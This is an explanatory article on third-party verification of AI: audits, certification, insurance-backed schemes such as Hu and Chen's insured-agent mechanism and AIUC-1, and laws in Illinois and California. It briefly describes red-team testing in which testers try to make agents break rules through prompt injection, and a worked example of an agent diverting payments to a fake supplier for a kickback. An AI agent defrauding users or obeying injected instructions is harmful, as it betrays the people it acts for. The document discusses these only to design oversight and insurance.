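# Voluntary and compulsory third-party verification of AI systems

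## What third-party verification is and what makes it voluntary or compulsory

Third-party verification of AI is an outside party's check of whether a claim about an AI system or the organisation behind it is true. The claim can be as narrow as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training, or as broad as its assurance that nobody can steal its most dangerous model. Outside checks are routine for company accounts, consumer products and food, but AI developers face fewer of them. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a developer that opens its records to outsiders currently tends to do so under a private contract and keeps much of the control over what they examine and publish.

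Third-party verification is voluntary if a developer can choose whether to be checked, and compulsory if an authority requires it. Developers who agree to a check usually do so in return for insurance or an advantage in a lawsuit, such as a defence or a presumption that they took reasonable care. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden. In September California enacted SB 813, which provides for state-approved verifiers but does not require anyone to hire one (text reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, surveys other ideas, including a single national testing body,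 government approval before release and assessors who work inside AI companies.

Earlier laws relied mostly on disclosure. California, New York and the European Union generally require developers to assess their own risks and publish what they find, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Brundage and colleagues think publishing more would not fully solve the problem of developers reporting on themselves, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Someone with access therefore has to examine those details on everyone else's behalf.

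### Who checks, and what

Third-party verification involves a verified party, a verifier and the people who rely on the result. The verified party is the developer or AI agent being examined. The verifier may be an auditor, certifier, insurer or public body. Users, investors, insurers and policymakers rely on its findings, mostly without seeing the evidence. Similarly, a company shows its books to an accountant, and shareholders read the accountant's opinion.

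These roles can overlap. An insurer that examines a developer before selling it a policy is both the verifier and the party with the largest stake in the result. Some of the people at risk have no role at all. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, gives the example of a rogue model that attacks a company that neither developed nor uses it. That company never chose the system and had no occasion to ask for a certificate.

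The phrase "third party" does not make clear how independent of the developer a verifier must be. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Glossary of Terms* (2024) distinguishes between organisations that audit themselves, those that contract a second party and those that face a third. By that wording, a verifier hired by the developer looks much like a second party. However, the agency reserves the word "audit" for independent evaluations, so the verifier must be independent, and a contract with the developer does not determine whether it is.

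A third party can check a developer's practices, a model or a deployed agent. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its information security and how it makes safety decisions, because a model can cause harm even if the company only uses it internally. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for private verifiers, focuses on the model. Its paper *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* contrasts an audit of a company's paperwork with a "crash-test of the product".

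An AI agent is a system that acts for someone over many steps, for example by using tools or making payments. A third party can check particular conduct by an agent. *Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2025) mentions a rule that an agent may never transfer more than one ether, a unit of cryptocurrency. An insurer can check the agent's transaction records against that rule.

A good result for one of these objects does not carry over to the others. A well-run company can release a faulty model, and a model that passed every test can become a dangerous agent once somebody connects it to a bank account. Results also go out of date at different speeds, since a company's governance changes slowly, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about a system may become misleading within days or weeks as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it.

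### Evaluation, audit and certification

An evaluation measures or describes the properties of a system or an organisation. Before some recent model releases, for instance, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the models and found safety problems, which the developers then addressed. An evaluation need not have a pass mark, and may only measure how much a model helps someone planning a cyberattack.

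An audit is a systematic check against stated criteria that ends in a report. For example, if a developer has promised that only a few named employees can access its model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), an auditor would read the access records, interview staff and report whether the developer had kept its promise. An auditor can check only the developer's own claims or apply outside standards regardless of those claims. The first kind of audit is easier to pass if the developer has promised little.

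Certification is a verifier's statement that the criteria were met. For example, the UL mark on a toaster or other electrical product shows that it passed a laboratory's tests, but not what the tests were. Something similar is beginning to emerge for AI agents. The insurance start-up AIUC has written a standard, AIUC-1, with safeguards that an auditor can check. According to Fortune (2025), the aim is to give businesses the kind of trust signal they already expect in cloud security.

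A certificate is easier to act on than an audit report, but it leaves out most of what the report contains, including partial failures. Both are only as useful as the criteria used to assess the system. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

### Four questions behind "voluntary" and "compulsory"

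People usually call a check voluntary or compulsory based on who decides whether it happens. Checks also differ in who picks the verifier, who pays, and what happens if the verified party refuses the check or fails it, and all of these can vary independently.

Five arrangements illustrate how third-party verification can be voluntary or compulsory. Hu and Chen propose that agents buy policies from insurers, which post a stake of money that they forfeit if the agent provably misbehaves. California's SB 813 relies on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private verifiers that a government approves to assess AI systems or developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a yearly audit. Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026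 but, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, did not publish it.

| Arrangement | Who decides whether a check happens | Who picks the verifier | Who pays | What follows refusal or failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured agent, as Hu and Chen propose it | The agent or its owner, though users can insist on coverage | The agent picks an insurer; users can demand particular insurers | The agent, through premiums | Without a policy, no high-stakes work. Proven misbehaviour costs the insurer its stake and can cost the agent a deposit |
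| California's SB 813 | The company that develops or uses the system | That company, from the IVOs the state approves | The company may pay, at market rates that do not depend on the result | No penalty for refusing. In a lawsuit, a completed audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |
| Illinois's audit law | The state, each year from 1 January 2028, for frontier developers with revenues above $500 million | The developer, provided neither side has a financial interest in the other | The developer, on terms that do not depend on the result | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, for having no audit or for breaking its own safety framework |
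| Compulsory insurance, as Weil proposes it | The state sets minimum coverage; insurers decide what to check | The developer, by choosing an insurer | The developer, through premiums | Demands for fixes, a higher premium, or no coverage, which would put the developer in breach of the law |
| Testing by a public body (the US federal framework) | Formally, the developer | No choice: the government is the verifier | Unpublished | Unpublished |

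In every row with published terms, the verified party chooses its verifier, within limits, and may well pay it. Making verification compulsory changes who decides whether it happens and the consequences of refusing, but it can leave this commercial relationship in place. Weil argues that verifiers whom developers choose and pay will gradually become lenient. If so, this concern applies to Illinois's compulsory audits as well as California's optional ones, even though both states forbid fees that depend on the result. Clients pay insurers too, but an insurer that misjudges a client has to pay claims. Much of the case for insurance rests on this difference, which none of the four questions captures.

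The last column also shows that verification can be formally voluntary but hard to refuse in practice. An agent's owner can go without insurance, but the agent then gets no valuable work where customers demand coverage. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the federal framework a "de facto" licensing system, even though it is formally voluntary.

Even when a check is compulsory, the consequences of a bad result can vary widely. In Illinois, a critical report does not by itself lead to a fine. The developer has to publish the report, with redactions, and risks a penalty if the developer broke its own framework. According to Fathom's comparison of recent proposals, OpenAI would give government an advisory role, a draft federal bill would allow court injunctions, and Anthropic thinks government should be able to block a release.

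### Three ideas from insurance and liability

Much of the argument over these arrangements turns on three older ideas about risk.

Adverse selection occurs when riskier parties are more likely to accept an offer because they know more about their own risk than the party making the offer. For example, a dental plan with one price for everybody appeals most to people whose teeth already hurt. Claims run high, the insurer raises the price, some people with healthy teeth leave, and the next round of claims is even higher. Hu and Chen expect this problem to be worse in a market for insuring AI agents, because an owner can change an agent's instructions or tools without the insurer noticing.

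Voluntary certification can also fail in the opposite way, when careful developers apply because they expect to pass and careless ones stay away and go unexamined. Brundage and colleagues worry that responsible firms will then pay for audits while the public remains exposed to the least responsible ones. They also note that without credible checks, a less cautious firm can make the same safety claims as a careful one for less money.

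Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. A cyclist whose insurance pays the full price of a new bicycle has less reason to buy a good lock. Insurers respond with deductibles (the cyclist pays the first part of any loss), exclusions, and premiums that rise after a claim. The same problem can arise if a certificate shields a developer from lawsuits. The injured person then bears the loss, and Weil argues that the developer has reason to do what the certificate requires and little more.

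Insurance can also make people more careful. A blog post from the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, gives fire insurance as an example. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for doing so, and therefore tends to spend too little on it. An insurer that covers most of the street saves money on every house that does not burn, so it has a reason to promote the precautions that individual owners neglect. Whether AI insurance would make developers more or less careful probably depends on how weak their incentives are to begin with and how closely insurers monitor them.

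A judgment-proof party cannot pay for the harm it may cause, so the threat of a lawsuit does not fully deter it. For example, a driver with no savings or insurance who injures a pedestrian will pay almost nothing, whatever the court awards. Large companies can be in the same position if the harm they might cause exceeds their assets. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets releases a system that has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can lose no more than $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. On financial grounds alone, it would not spend more than that on prevention.

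Drivers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause, and nearly every US state deals with this by making car insurance compulsory. Weil would extend the principle to frontier AI developers, reasoning that without a mandate they have little motive to insure against judgments they could never pay. But insurers' capital is finite too. Weil puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at an estimated $16 trillion and accepts that no private pool of money could cover a loss that large. The insurer is therefore also judgment-proof for the most extreme catastrophes, and its premium is a poor measure of the danger they pose.

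### The points in dispute

Supporters of the different arrangements disagree on five matters.

1. Who takes part. A check that developers can decline may miss the ones that most need it, unless customers, insurers or courts make declining expensive.
2. Whether verifiers report accurately. Verifiers want repeat business, and a public body able to catch the lenient ones would need much of the expertise that governments hoped to find in private hands.
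3. What the verified party must reveal. Illinois gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Hu and Chen would let a chosen insurer inspect an agent's private records, possibly through a trusted execution environment (TEE), protected hardware that can run a check on secret data and attest to what it ran.
4. How free the choice is. Consent means less when refusal shuts an agent out of its market or puts a developer at odds with its government, while compulsion has limits of its own in law and in practice.
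5. What follows a refused or failed check. The consequence may be a higher premium, a weaker position in court, a fine or a halted release, and these differ greatly in how much they would matter to a company with billions of dollars at stake.

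## The case for verification in exchange for insurance

Insurers, unlike most verifiers, lose money when they misjudge a risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 500 firms in the United Kingdom sell assurance services for AI. Few if any of them hold certification from the national accreditation service, and they generally have no financial stake to match the risks they assess. Because an insurer has such a stake, it has reason to examine a client closely before selling a policy and to keep monitoring it afterwards. It can also charge a badly run client more, whereas a certifier can only pass or fail it.

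This arrangement can spread without legislation if customers ask for coverage. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, describes how. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers against copyright claims over its Copilot tools, and within months OpenAI, Adobe and others offered something similar. Smaller vendors have bought insurance to make equally credible promises. They need a policy to win large contracts, and they have to install the safeguards the insurer asks for to get one. Surveys suggest plenty of demand. In one that Trout and colleagues cite, over 90 percent of business leaders wanted coverage tailored to generative AI, and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10 percent more for it. But people often don't buy things they say they would pay for, and sales so far have been small.

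The argument extends to frontier developers, who have too little reason to take care, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026). They are racing for a very large market. Each pays the full cost of its own safety research while competitors share the benefit, and each would like its rivals to do the work of preventing an accident that turns the public against the whole industry. An insurer is outside the race and has to hold capital against rare, large losses. Even crude pricing could help. If an insurer cannot tell careful developers from careless ones and charges by size and scale of deployment, the premium gives developers no reason to add safeguards, but they still pay more as they deploy more.

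Trout, a committed supporter of insurance, accepts that an insurer sometimes saves more money by hiring lawyers than by preventing harm. After some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, because the findings could have become evidence of negligence. Trout proposes disclosure rules and clearer liability to fix this. Both have to come from government, so private contracts would not be enough on their own. Insurers' record as safety regulators in other industries is also disputed.

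Much of this case comes from people with a commercial interest in it. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, the start-up behind the AIUC-1 standard, and Trout works there, although the research for the 2026 post predates that job.

### How an insured agent works

Hu and Chen, of the University of Oxford, work out the bargain in detail for AI agents. They start from the problem that a new agent costs almost nothing to create, so one that cheats can disappear and come back under another name. Making every agent lock up its own money would discourage this, but it would tie up a lot of capital, and somebody would still have to judge whether an agent had misbehaved. Hu and Chen propose that a specialist post the money and do most of the judging.

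Hu and Chen's mechanism has four roles, which software or institutions could fill. A user delegates tasks, such as negotiating a purchase, to a service agent. An insurer vouches for the agent with its own money, and an adjudicator settles disputes for a fee. Hu and Chen call the adjudicator the "verifier", but the insurer does the routine checking.

1. Underwriting. The agent applies to one or more insurers. An insurer looks at the agent's code, past behaviour and safeguards, sets a premium, and posts a stake in a registry that links the money to the agent's identity. The agent may also leave a deposit that the insurer can seize after proven misbehaviour. Their contract fixes the amount of coverage, the exclusions, the admissible evidence and the deadlines for claims.
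2. Proof of coverage. The insurer issues a signed credential, which the agent shows to prospective users. A user can insist on a minimum amount of coverage or on particular insurers.
3. Claim. A user who suffers harm sends the insurer evidence and a small bond, which discourages frivolous claims. The insurer reads the agent's logs and either pays or refuses.
4. Escalation. After a refusal, the user can post a further bond. The insurer has to match it, and the dispute goes to the adjudicator.
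5. Adjudication. If the claim is valid, the user receives compensation from the insurer's stake and possibly from the agent's deposit. If it is invalid, the user loses the bond and pays the adjudicator's fee.
6. Loss of stake. Whatever the adjudicator takes from the stake is the insurer's loss, which gives the insurer a motive to vet agents before accepting them and to monitor them afterwards.

The agent opens its private logs to the insurer it has chosen, perhaps through a trusted execution environment, though this hardware has known security flaws. Hu and Chen describe verification as a "mutually desired event" because it gives the agent access to valuable work and helps the insurer avoid losses.

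One insurer is unlikely to understand every kind of task, so Hu and Chen propose layers of insurers. A safety insurer would examine the agent's prompts and try to make it break its rules, while a financial insurer would check its spending limits and transactions. A master insurer above them would treat an agent with both certificates as a lower risk and post the final bond. A new developer could then rely on the reputations of respected specialists. However, the specialists need to lose money when their certificates prove wrong. Otherwise they are ordinary certifiers, and only the master insurer has money at stake.

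### The theorem and an example

Hu and Chen model a single job as a game in which the agent moves first, followed by the user, the insurer, and the user again. For example, an agent that buys supplies for a small company could pay $10,000 to a fake supplier in return for a $6,000 kickback to the agent's owner. These values and the others below are made up for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
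|---|---|---|
| L | The user's loss if the agent misbehaves | $10,000 |
| G | The agent's gain from misbehaving once | $6,000 |
| S_A | The agent's deposit with the insurer | $2,000 |
| V_future | The value today of the agent's future business and of staying insurable | $5,000 |
| S_I | The insurer's stake | $12,000 |
| B | The bond that each side posts on escalation | $1,000 |
| F | The adjudicator's fee | $500 |
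| R | The cost to the insurer's reputation if the adjudicator finds that it refused a valid claim | $3,000 |

The theorem has three conditions:

- Access to justice: 2L + B > F. A user with a valid claim should do better by escalating than by giving up. In the example, $21,000 is greater than $500.
- Solvency: S_I ≥ L. The stake has to cover the loss. Here $12,000 covers $10,000.
- Deterrence: S_A + V_future > G. The agent has to lose more than it gains. Here it would lose $7,000 to gain $6,000.

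Hu and Chen prove that if all three hold, the game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that no player would want to abandon at any point. In this equilibrium the agent is honest, the insurer pays valid claims and rejects invalid ones, and the user escalates only valid disputes.

The proof works backwards from the last move. By the printed formula, a user with a valid claim gets L + B − F, or $10,500, from escalating and −L, or −$10,000, from giving up, so the user escalates. The insurer expects this and pays at once, because paying costs it $8,000 (the loss minus the agent's deposit), while refusing would cost $14,500 (the loss plus the bond, the fee and the damage to its reputation). The agent expects the insurer to pay, and cheating would bring in $6,000 but cost $7,000, so the agent stays honest. The adjudicator never has to act, because the threat of calling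 it is enough.

### Testing the proof

This proof miscalculates the user's payoff in two ways. The formula includes the $10,000 harm when the user gives up, but leaves it out when the user escalates and wins, counting only the compensation. It also charges the winning user the adjudicator's fee, although under Hu and Chen's rules the loser pays, and the proof has already charged that fee to the insurer.

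| Version | Payoff from escalating a valid claim | Payoff from giving up | Condition for escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | L + B − F | −L | 2L + B > F |
| Counting the harm | B − F | −L | L + B > F |
| Counting the harm, with the loser paying the fee | B | −L | L + B > 0, which always holds |

With both corrections, the user in the example recovers the loss and wins the insurer's bond, ending up $1,000 ahead. The theorem no longer requires the first condition, only solvency and deterrence, so it is stronger than Hu and Chen's version.

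Who pays the fee still matters for small claims. With a loss of $300, a bond of $100 and a fee of $500, the printed condition holds, since $700 is greater than $500. But if winning users had to pay the fee, a user would lose $400 by escalating and winning, and only $300 by giving up. Insurers could then refuse small claims and expect users to give up. The rule that the loser pays prevents this, at least for users who can afford the bond.

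The insurer's stake ensures that the user gets paid, but it is not part of the deterrence condition, because the agent stands to lose only its own deposit and its future business. An agent that is new or can easily change its name has little future business to lose. If V_future is close to zero in the example, the deposit has to exceed $6,000, so insurance saves a new agent much less capital than it first appears to.

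Hu and Chen also assume that cheating is always detected and proven. If this happens only with probability q, the agent expects to lose only a fraction q of its deposit and future business, so deterrence needs roughly q(S_A + V_future) > G. In the example, q has to be above about 86 percent. If only half of all cheating is detected and proven, the deposit has to rise from $2,000 to more than $7,000, which is more than the agent could gain by cheating. The alternative is to detect more cheating, which is probably the most useful thing an insurer with access to the logs can do. The theorem leaves out that benefit because it assumes q is already 100 percent.

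Many failures of AI agents involve no decision to cheat. For example, an agent may misread an invoice or obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. The risk of losing a deposit can still give the owner a reason to test the agent more carefully, but some accidents will remain, and premiums have to cover them. Hu and Chen leave premiums out of the players' payoffs, so their result concerns conduct under a policy that both sides have already accepted. It leaves open whether insurers could offer policies at a price that agents would pay.

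The solvency condition covers one loss to one user. An insurer might cover 200 AI agents like the one in the example, each with a 1 percent chance per year of causing a $10,000 loss. If the agents fail independently, the insurer expects about two claims a year, and a shared reserve of $80,000 would almost always be enough. But if all 200 run on the same base model and a faulty update makes them fail together, the claims come to $2 million. In general, the insurer needs S_I ≥ kL, where k is the number of losses that can happen at once.

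The insurer could lock up a separate $10,000 for every agent. If capital costs 10 percent a year, that adds $1,000 to each annual premium, ten times the expected claim of $100. Insurance is normally cheap because clients rarely all need the money at once, but agents that share a base model are more likely to fail together. Hu and Chen list correlated failure among the problems they have not solved.

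Finally, the theorem assumes an adjudicator that never makes mistakes, although the mechanism could tolerate occasional errors. In the example, an insurer would gain by refusing valid claims only if the adjudicator wrongly sided with it more than about 42 percent of the time. A lasting bias towards insurers is more dangerous, because it could push the error rate that high for a whole class of claims. Hu and Chen want to avoid relying on a single trusted verifier, and they point out that agents' tasks are varied, private and often ambiguous. The adjudicator would face the same difficulties in a dispute. The mechanism makes appeals to the adjudicator rare, but everyone's good behaviour still depends on the adjudicator being competent and honest.

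### AIUC-1 and the policies on sale

No insurer appears to sell anything as automatic as Hu and Chen's mechanism. The closest equivalent is AIUC-1 certification, which AIUC pairs with insurance. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* suggests the certification for agents that deal with customers, handle confidential data or run critical workflows.

The standard combines paperwork with tests. It has requirements for security, safety and reliability, according to *What is AIUC-1* by ElevenLabs, a voice-generation company that was AIUC's first public insurance customer. For security, outside testers try to make the agent break its rules or use tools without permission, for example through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the agent reads. The safety requirements cover harmful outputs, such as bad high-risk advice, and when an agent should hand a case to a human.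 The reliability requirements cover hallucinations, which are false statements that the model makes up. According to Fieldguide (2026), a certified company that makes software for auditors, testers run thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents and repeat the tests at least quarterly.

AIUC-1 is more specific than the older standards. Trout and colleagues compare how it and three others deal with hallucinations. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, does not mention the problem and only requires organisations to define and document their own checks. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework recommends safeguards but offers no certification. The Cloud Security Alliance's scheme has a general control for invalid outputs. AIUC-1 prescribes particular safeguards, such as filters that compare answers with source material, and an agent must pass outside tests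 to be certified. The drawbacks are a heavier burden on companies and requirements that AIUC revises every quarter. AIUC-1 also has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models, so a certificate covers only what a business has built on top of a model.

AIUC wrote the standard, accredits the auditors who apply it and arranges the insurance. The first auditor it accredited was Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm. In 2026 AIUC also announced a joint offering with the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, explains that the offering pairs AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a service company's general controls, such as those for security. SOC 2 does not cover the particular risks of AI agents, and the quarterly AIUC-1 tests would fill that gap. Desai, who runs Schellman, which sells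 this kind of work, calls the combination promising but warns that better methods do not guarantee credible results unless the assessors are competent and independent.

Some well-known companies have signed up. Stan (2026) reports in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* that Lovable became the first platform for coding agents to earn the certificate, which comes with insurance from the Lloyd's market in London. Lovable was targeting corporate procurement departments, which fits the theory that vendors accept verification to win contracts. KPMG has had one of its own AI systems certified and names Harvey, Cursor and Fin among the other holders.

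Buyers still have few policies to choose from. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* describes most of the sellers in the table below. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) describes Cowbell's latest product.

| Seller | What it sells | What it relies on to judge the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A performance warranty, on offer since 2018, that pays if a model becomes less accurate than agreed or discriminates | Agreed performance thresholds |
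| Armilla AI | Standalone liability coverage | Experience from more than 500 evaluations of AI systems |
| AIUC | Liability coverage for certified agents | Simulated attacks under AIUC-1 |
| Testudo | Liability coverage | Data on AI lawsuits, still sparse |
| Cowbell | A standalone policy for small and medium-sized firms, launched in November 2026 | Its cyber ratings have included AI factors since July 2026 |

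Many other technology companies buy an ordinary professional policy with a clause about AI added. The insurer sets the price by revenue, headcount, sector and past claims, as it would for payroll software, and nobody examines the model. Companies can therefore buy insurance without accepting a check, and at present they often do. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from policies that never mention AI. A company with such accidental coverage has little reason to let anybody inspect its agents, although this will change as more insurers exclude AI from ordinary policies. The coverage may also fail when a company needs it. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) argues that the risks of agents do not fit neatly into existing categories such as cyber or product liability.

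The incentives are also weaker than in Hu and Chen's model. AIUC is a Lloyd's coverholder, so it writes policies on behalf of an insurer, Beazley, whose capital pays the claims. If AIUC certifies a bad agent, it may lose its reputation and its relationship with Beazley, but it doesn't bear most of the losses unless their contract makes it share them. Insurance Thought Leadership also objects that test results are not independent when the evaluator sells the insurance. This probably matters most to outsiders who want to rely on the results. Beazley has good reason to want accurate results, as long as it can tell whether they are accurate.

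That may be difficult because an insurer needs to know how a test score relates to the frequency and cost of claims, and Insurance Thought Leadership has seen no public demonstration of such a link. A model's hallucination rate, for example, varies with the test questions, the model version and the business using it. Access is another obstacle, because policyholders fear that an insurer will use their internal data against them in a dispute over a claim. Insurers also sometimes prefer not to look, because an insurer that finds a weakness and does nothing about it can face a claim for professional negligence. Both sides can therefore have reasons to avoid what Hu and Chen describe as a "mutually desired event".

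Because of these difficulties, insurers sell little dedicated AI liability coverage. Insurance Thought Leadership calls the total premium "immaterial". The largest policies pay up to $50 million, but Trout and colleagues think the largest deployments need ten to a hundred times as much.

### A plan for a larger market

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, is a plan for closing that gap. The research centre GovAI lists it among its publications, but only one of the 37 authors is from GovAI. The lead author and three others work for AIUC, five work for the insurers QBE and Generali, and another five work for insurance brokers. The other authors include researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Brundage and Weil, who argue for different arrangements in other work. Authors other than Trout do not necessarily endorse every claim. The paper discloses AIUC's conflict of interest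 where it compares AIUC-1 with other standards.

AIUC's economic estimates warrant some caution. For example, it calculates that about $200 billion of US output over ten years depends on insurers fulfilling their role. It got this figure by changing one input in an International Monetary Fund model, without access to the full model.

The practical proposals are more useful. According to the paper, policies worth billions of dollars are possible by 2030 if the industry develops eight things: shared data on incidents, models of losses that hit many clients at once, technical standards, clear contracts, better selection of clients, better pricing, continuous monitoring and competent handling of claims. These depend on one another. For instance, a contract might exclude losses that originate in a supplier's model, but an insurer can enforce the exclusion only if the client kept detailed logs,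 which clients are more likely to do if a standard requires it.

Pricing is where verification would affect a client most directly. The authors suggest this formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident, and testers can estimate its upper end by attacking the agent. Probability is the chance of an incident per task, which testers can estimate by running the agent under normal conditions before there are enough claims to study. Exposure is how much the client uses the agent. The remaining factors adjust for the agent's design and safeguards, the industry it works in, and the risk that one fault causes losses for many clients.

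Suppose an incident costs $20,000 and occurs once in 100,000 tasks, and the client runs 500,000 tasks a year. The expected loss is $100,000. With a sector factor of 1.5 for finance, an accumulation factor of 1.2 and a profit margin of 10 percent, the premium is $200,000. If better safeguards reduce the system factor from 1 to 0.8, the premium falls to $160,000. The client then has a reason to spend up to $40,000 a year on those safeguards, and the insurer has a reason to check that they work.

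Insurance prices that ignore differences in risk can drive away customers with low-risk agents. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on pricing insurance for agents from records of what they do, estimates that under a flat premium these customers subsidise those with financial agents by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode and then leave the pool. However, the paper's proposed method needs comparable past cases, and the paper rules it out for agents that explore freely, improve themselves or set new goals, which are probably the agents that most need checking.

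In the short term, the insurance plan calls for frequent audits, with a chance for clients to fix problems between them. A client that doesn't fix its problems would pay more or lose its policy. Later, cloud companies and model developers could send insurers data on how clients use their agents, such as which tools the agents call and whether the safety filters are on. This would make it cheaper to insure small businesses.

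The plan has an important gap, which the authors largely acknowledge. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80 percent of the market for models that businesses build on, so one faulty model could lead to thousands of claims. Each company offers several kinds of model, and many developers keep a rival's model ready as a backup, which gives some protection. The authors still advise insurers to exclude losses from failures of the underlying model for now. That is sensible for insurers, but an insurer that does not pay for a model's failures has little reason to examine the model or its developer. Like AIUC-1, these policies would mostly lead to checks on the businesses that use frontier models.

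Frontier developers would need a different arrangement. Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy enough coverage, and expects large developers to set up subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Such a subsidiary is not independent enough to restrain its parent. Trout prefers a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its policyholders, as US nuclear operators have. Each developer would help pay for the others' accidents, so each would want the mutual to inspect the rest. But developers would have to disclose a lot to a body that their competitors partly control, and with so few members, one very large accident could exhaust the fund. Trout and colleagues expect private markets to offer some coverage for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion and almost none above that.

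## The case for voluntary certification backed by government

Supporters of government-backed certification would encourage developers to accept outside checks voluntarily by changing what an injured person has to prove in court. Only lawmakers and courts can make that change, though an insurer can pay a developer's legal bills. In 2025, Dean Ball, a policy writer who briefly advised the White House on AI, proposed that private bodies authorised and overseen by the government certify frontier developers who opt in. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Fathom promotes a similar model for a wider range of AI systems, in which independent verification organisations (IVOs) do the certifying.

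In general form, the model works like this:

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a very low chance that a model helps someone build a biological weapon.
2. Private organisations apply for approval as IVOs. Each explains how it would measure whether a system achieves those outcomes, and the government approves the ones it considers competent and independent.
3. A developer that wants certification picks an approved IVO, gives it access and fixes the problems it finds.
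4. The IVO certifies the system and keeps monitoring it, because later changes could make it more dangerous. It can withdraw the certificate.
5. The certificate helps the developer win customers and, in some versions, lawsuits. The government supervises the IVOs and can revoke their approval.

The argument for leaving testing to independent verification organisations (IVOs) is mainly about expertise and speed. Elected governments have the authority to decide how much risk the public should bear, but they struggle to hire people who can test a frontier model, and a test written into law might be out of date before the law takes effect. An IVO can revise its tests without waiting for a legislature. It can also specialise, so a verifier of medical chatbots would not need to know much about cyberweapons. If several IVOs try different methods, officials can compare the results, and a bad method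 would affect only one IVO's clients.

Developers would also learn in advance what the law expects of them. A person who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Courts have decided few cases about what reasonable care means for an AI developer, so a company may find out only years later, when a jury considers an accident. A certificate could settle much of the question before release.

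Certification under an early draft of California's SB 813 was meant to start a "race to the top" on safety. That depends on whether customers can tell strict verifiers from lenient ones. If they can't, developers may choose whichever verifier is easiest to satisfy.

### What a certificate could be worth in court

A hypothetical case can illustrate the different strengths of legal protection. An energy company uses a certified AI model to control the heating in holiday flats. During a cold spell the model turns off the heating in an empty flat to save money. The pipes burst, and water does $400,000 of damage to the flat below. The owner of that flat, who has never dealt with the developer, sues it for negligence. An email in the developer's files shows that an engineer warned of this fault two months before release, but the IVO never tested for it.

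An affirmative defence lets a defendant win by proving a separate fact, even if everything the other side alleges is true. If certification is an affirmative defence, the developer only has to show that its certificate was valid on the day of the flood, and the email makes no difference. It might even end the case before the owner's lawyers could obtain the email.

A rebuttable presumption is something a court assumes until it sees evidence to the contrary. Here the court would assume that the developer took reasonable care. The owner could present the email as evidence against this, and the case would then go ahead much like any other.

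If the certificate is merely admissible as evidence, the court doesn't assume anything based on it. The jury can hear that an IVO checked the model but never tested what it would do in freezing weather, and then decides how much weight to give the certificate.

| Effect of the certificate | If the owner has the email | If the owner has no evidence of carelessness |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative defence | The developer wins | The developer wins |
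| Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | The owner can win | The developer wins |
| Admissible evidence | The owner can win | The developer probably wins, because the owner has to prove negligence anyway |

A presumption therefore protects the developer less than it may seem to. The owner would have to prove carelessness even without it, although it might help the developer end a weak case early or impress a jury. Some presumptions are stronger and require the other side to prove the opposite.

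An affirmative defence is much stronger than a presumption of reasonable care, and it can also defeat claims that don't depend on carelessness. Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product can be liable however careful it was. Whether AI models count as products is unsettled. If they do, the presumption would be of little use against such a claim, but a defence that covered all claims for injury or property damage would still work.

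Ball's proposal is narrower in a different way, because it concerns misuse by customers. Nobody misused the heating model, so the developer would probably have to defend this case without special protection.

### How SB 813 lost its legal protection

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists should keep patient records. State senator Jerry McNerney replaced the text with a plan for private AI verifiers, then called multistakeholder regulatory organisations. The Senate Rules Committee's floor analysis of the January 2026 version lists Fathom as the bill's official source. The text changed further after McNerney's rewrite, and the news organisation CalMatters reprints the successive versions.

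| Version | Who would approve verifiers | What verifiers would judge | What a developer would gain in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI draft, 2025 | The Attorney General | Whether the developer took "heightened care" and followed best practice | An affirmative defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
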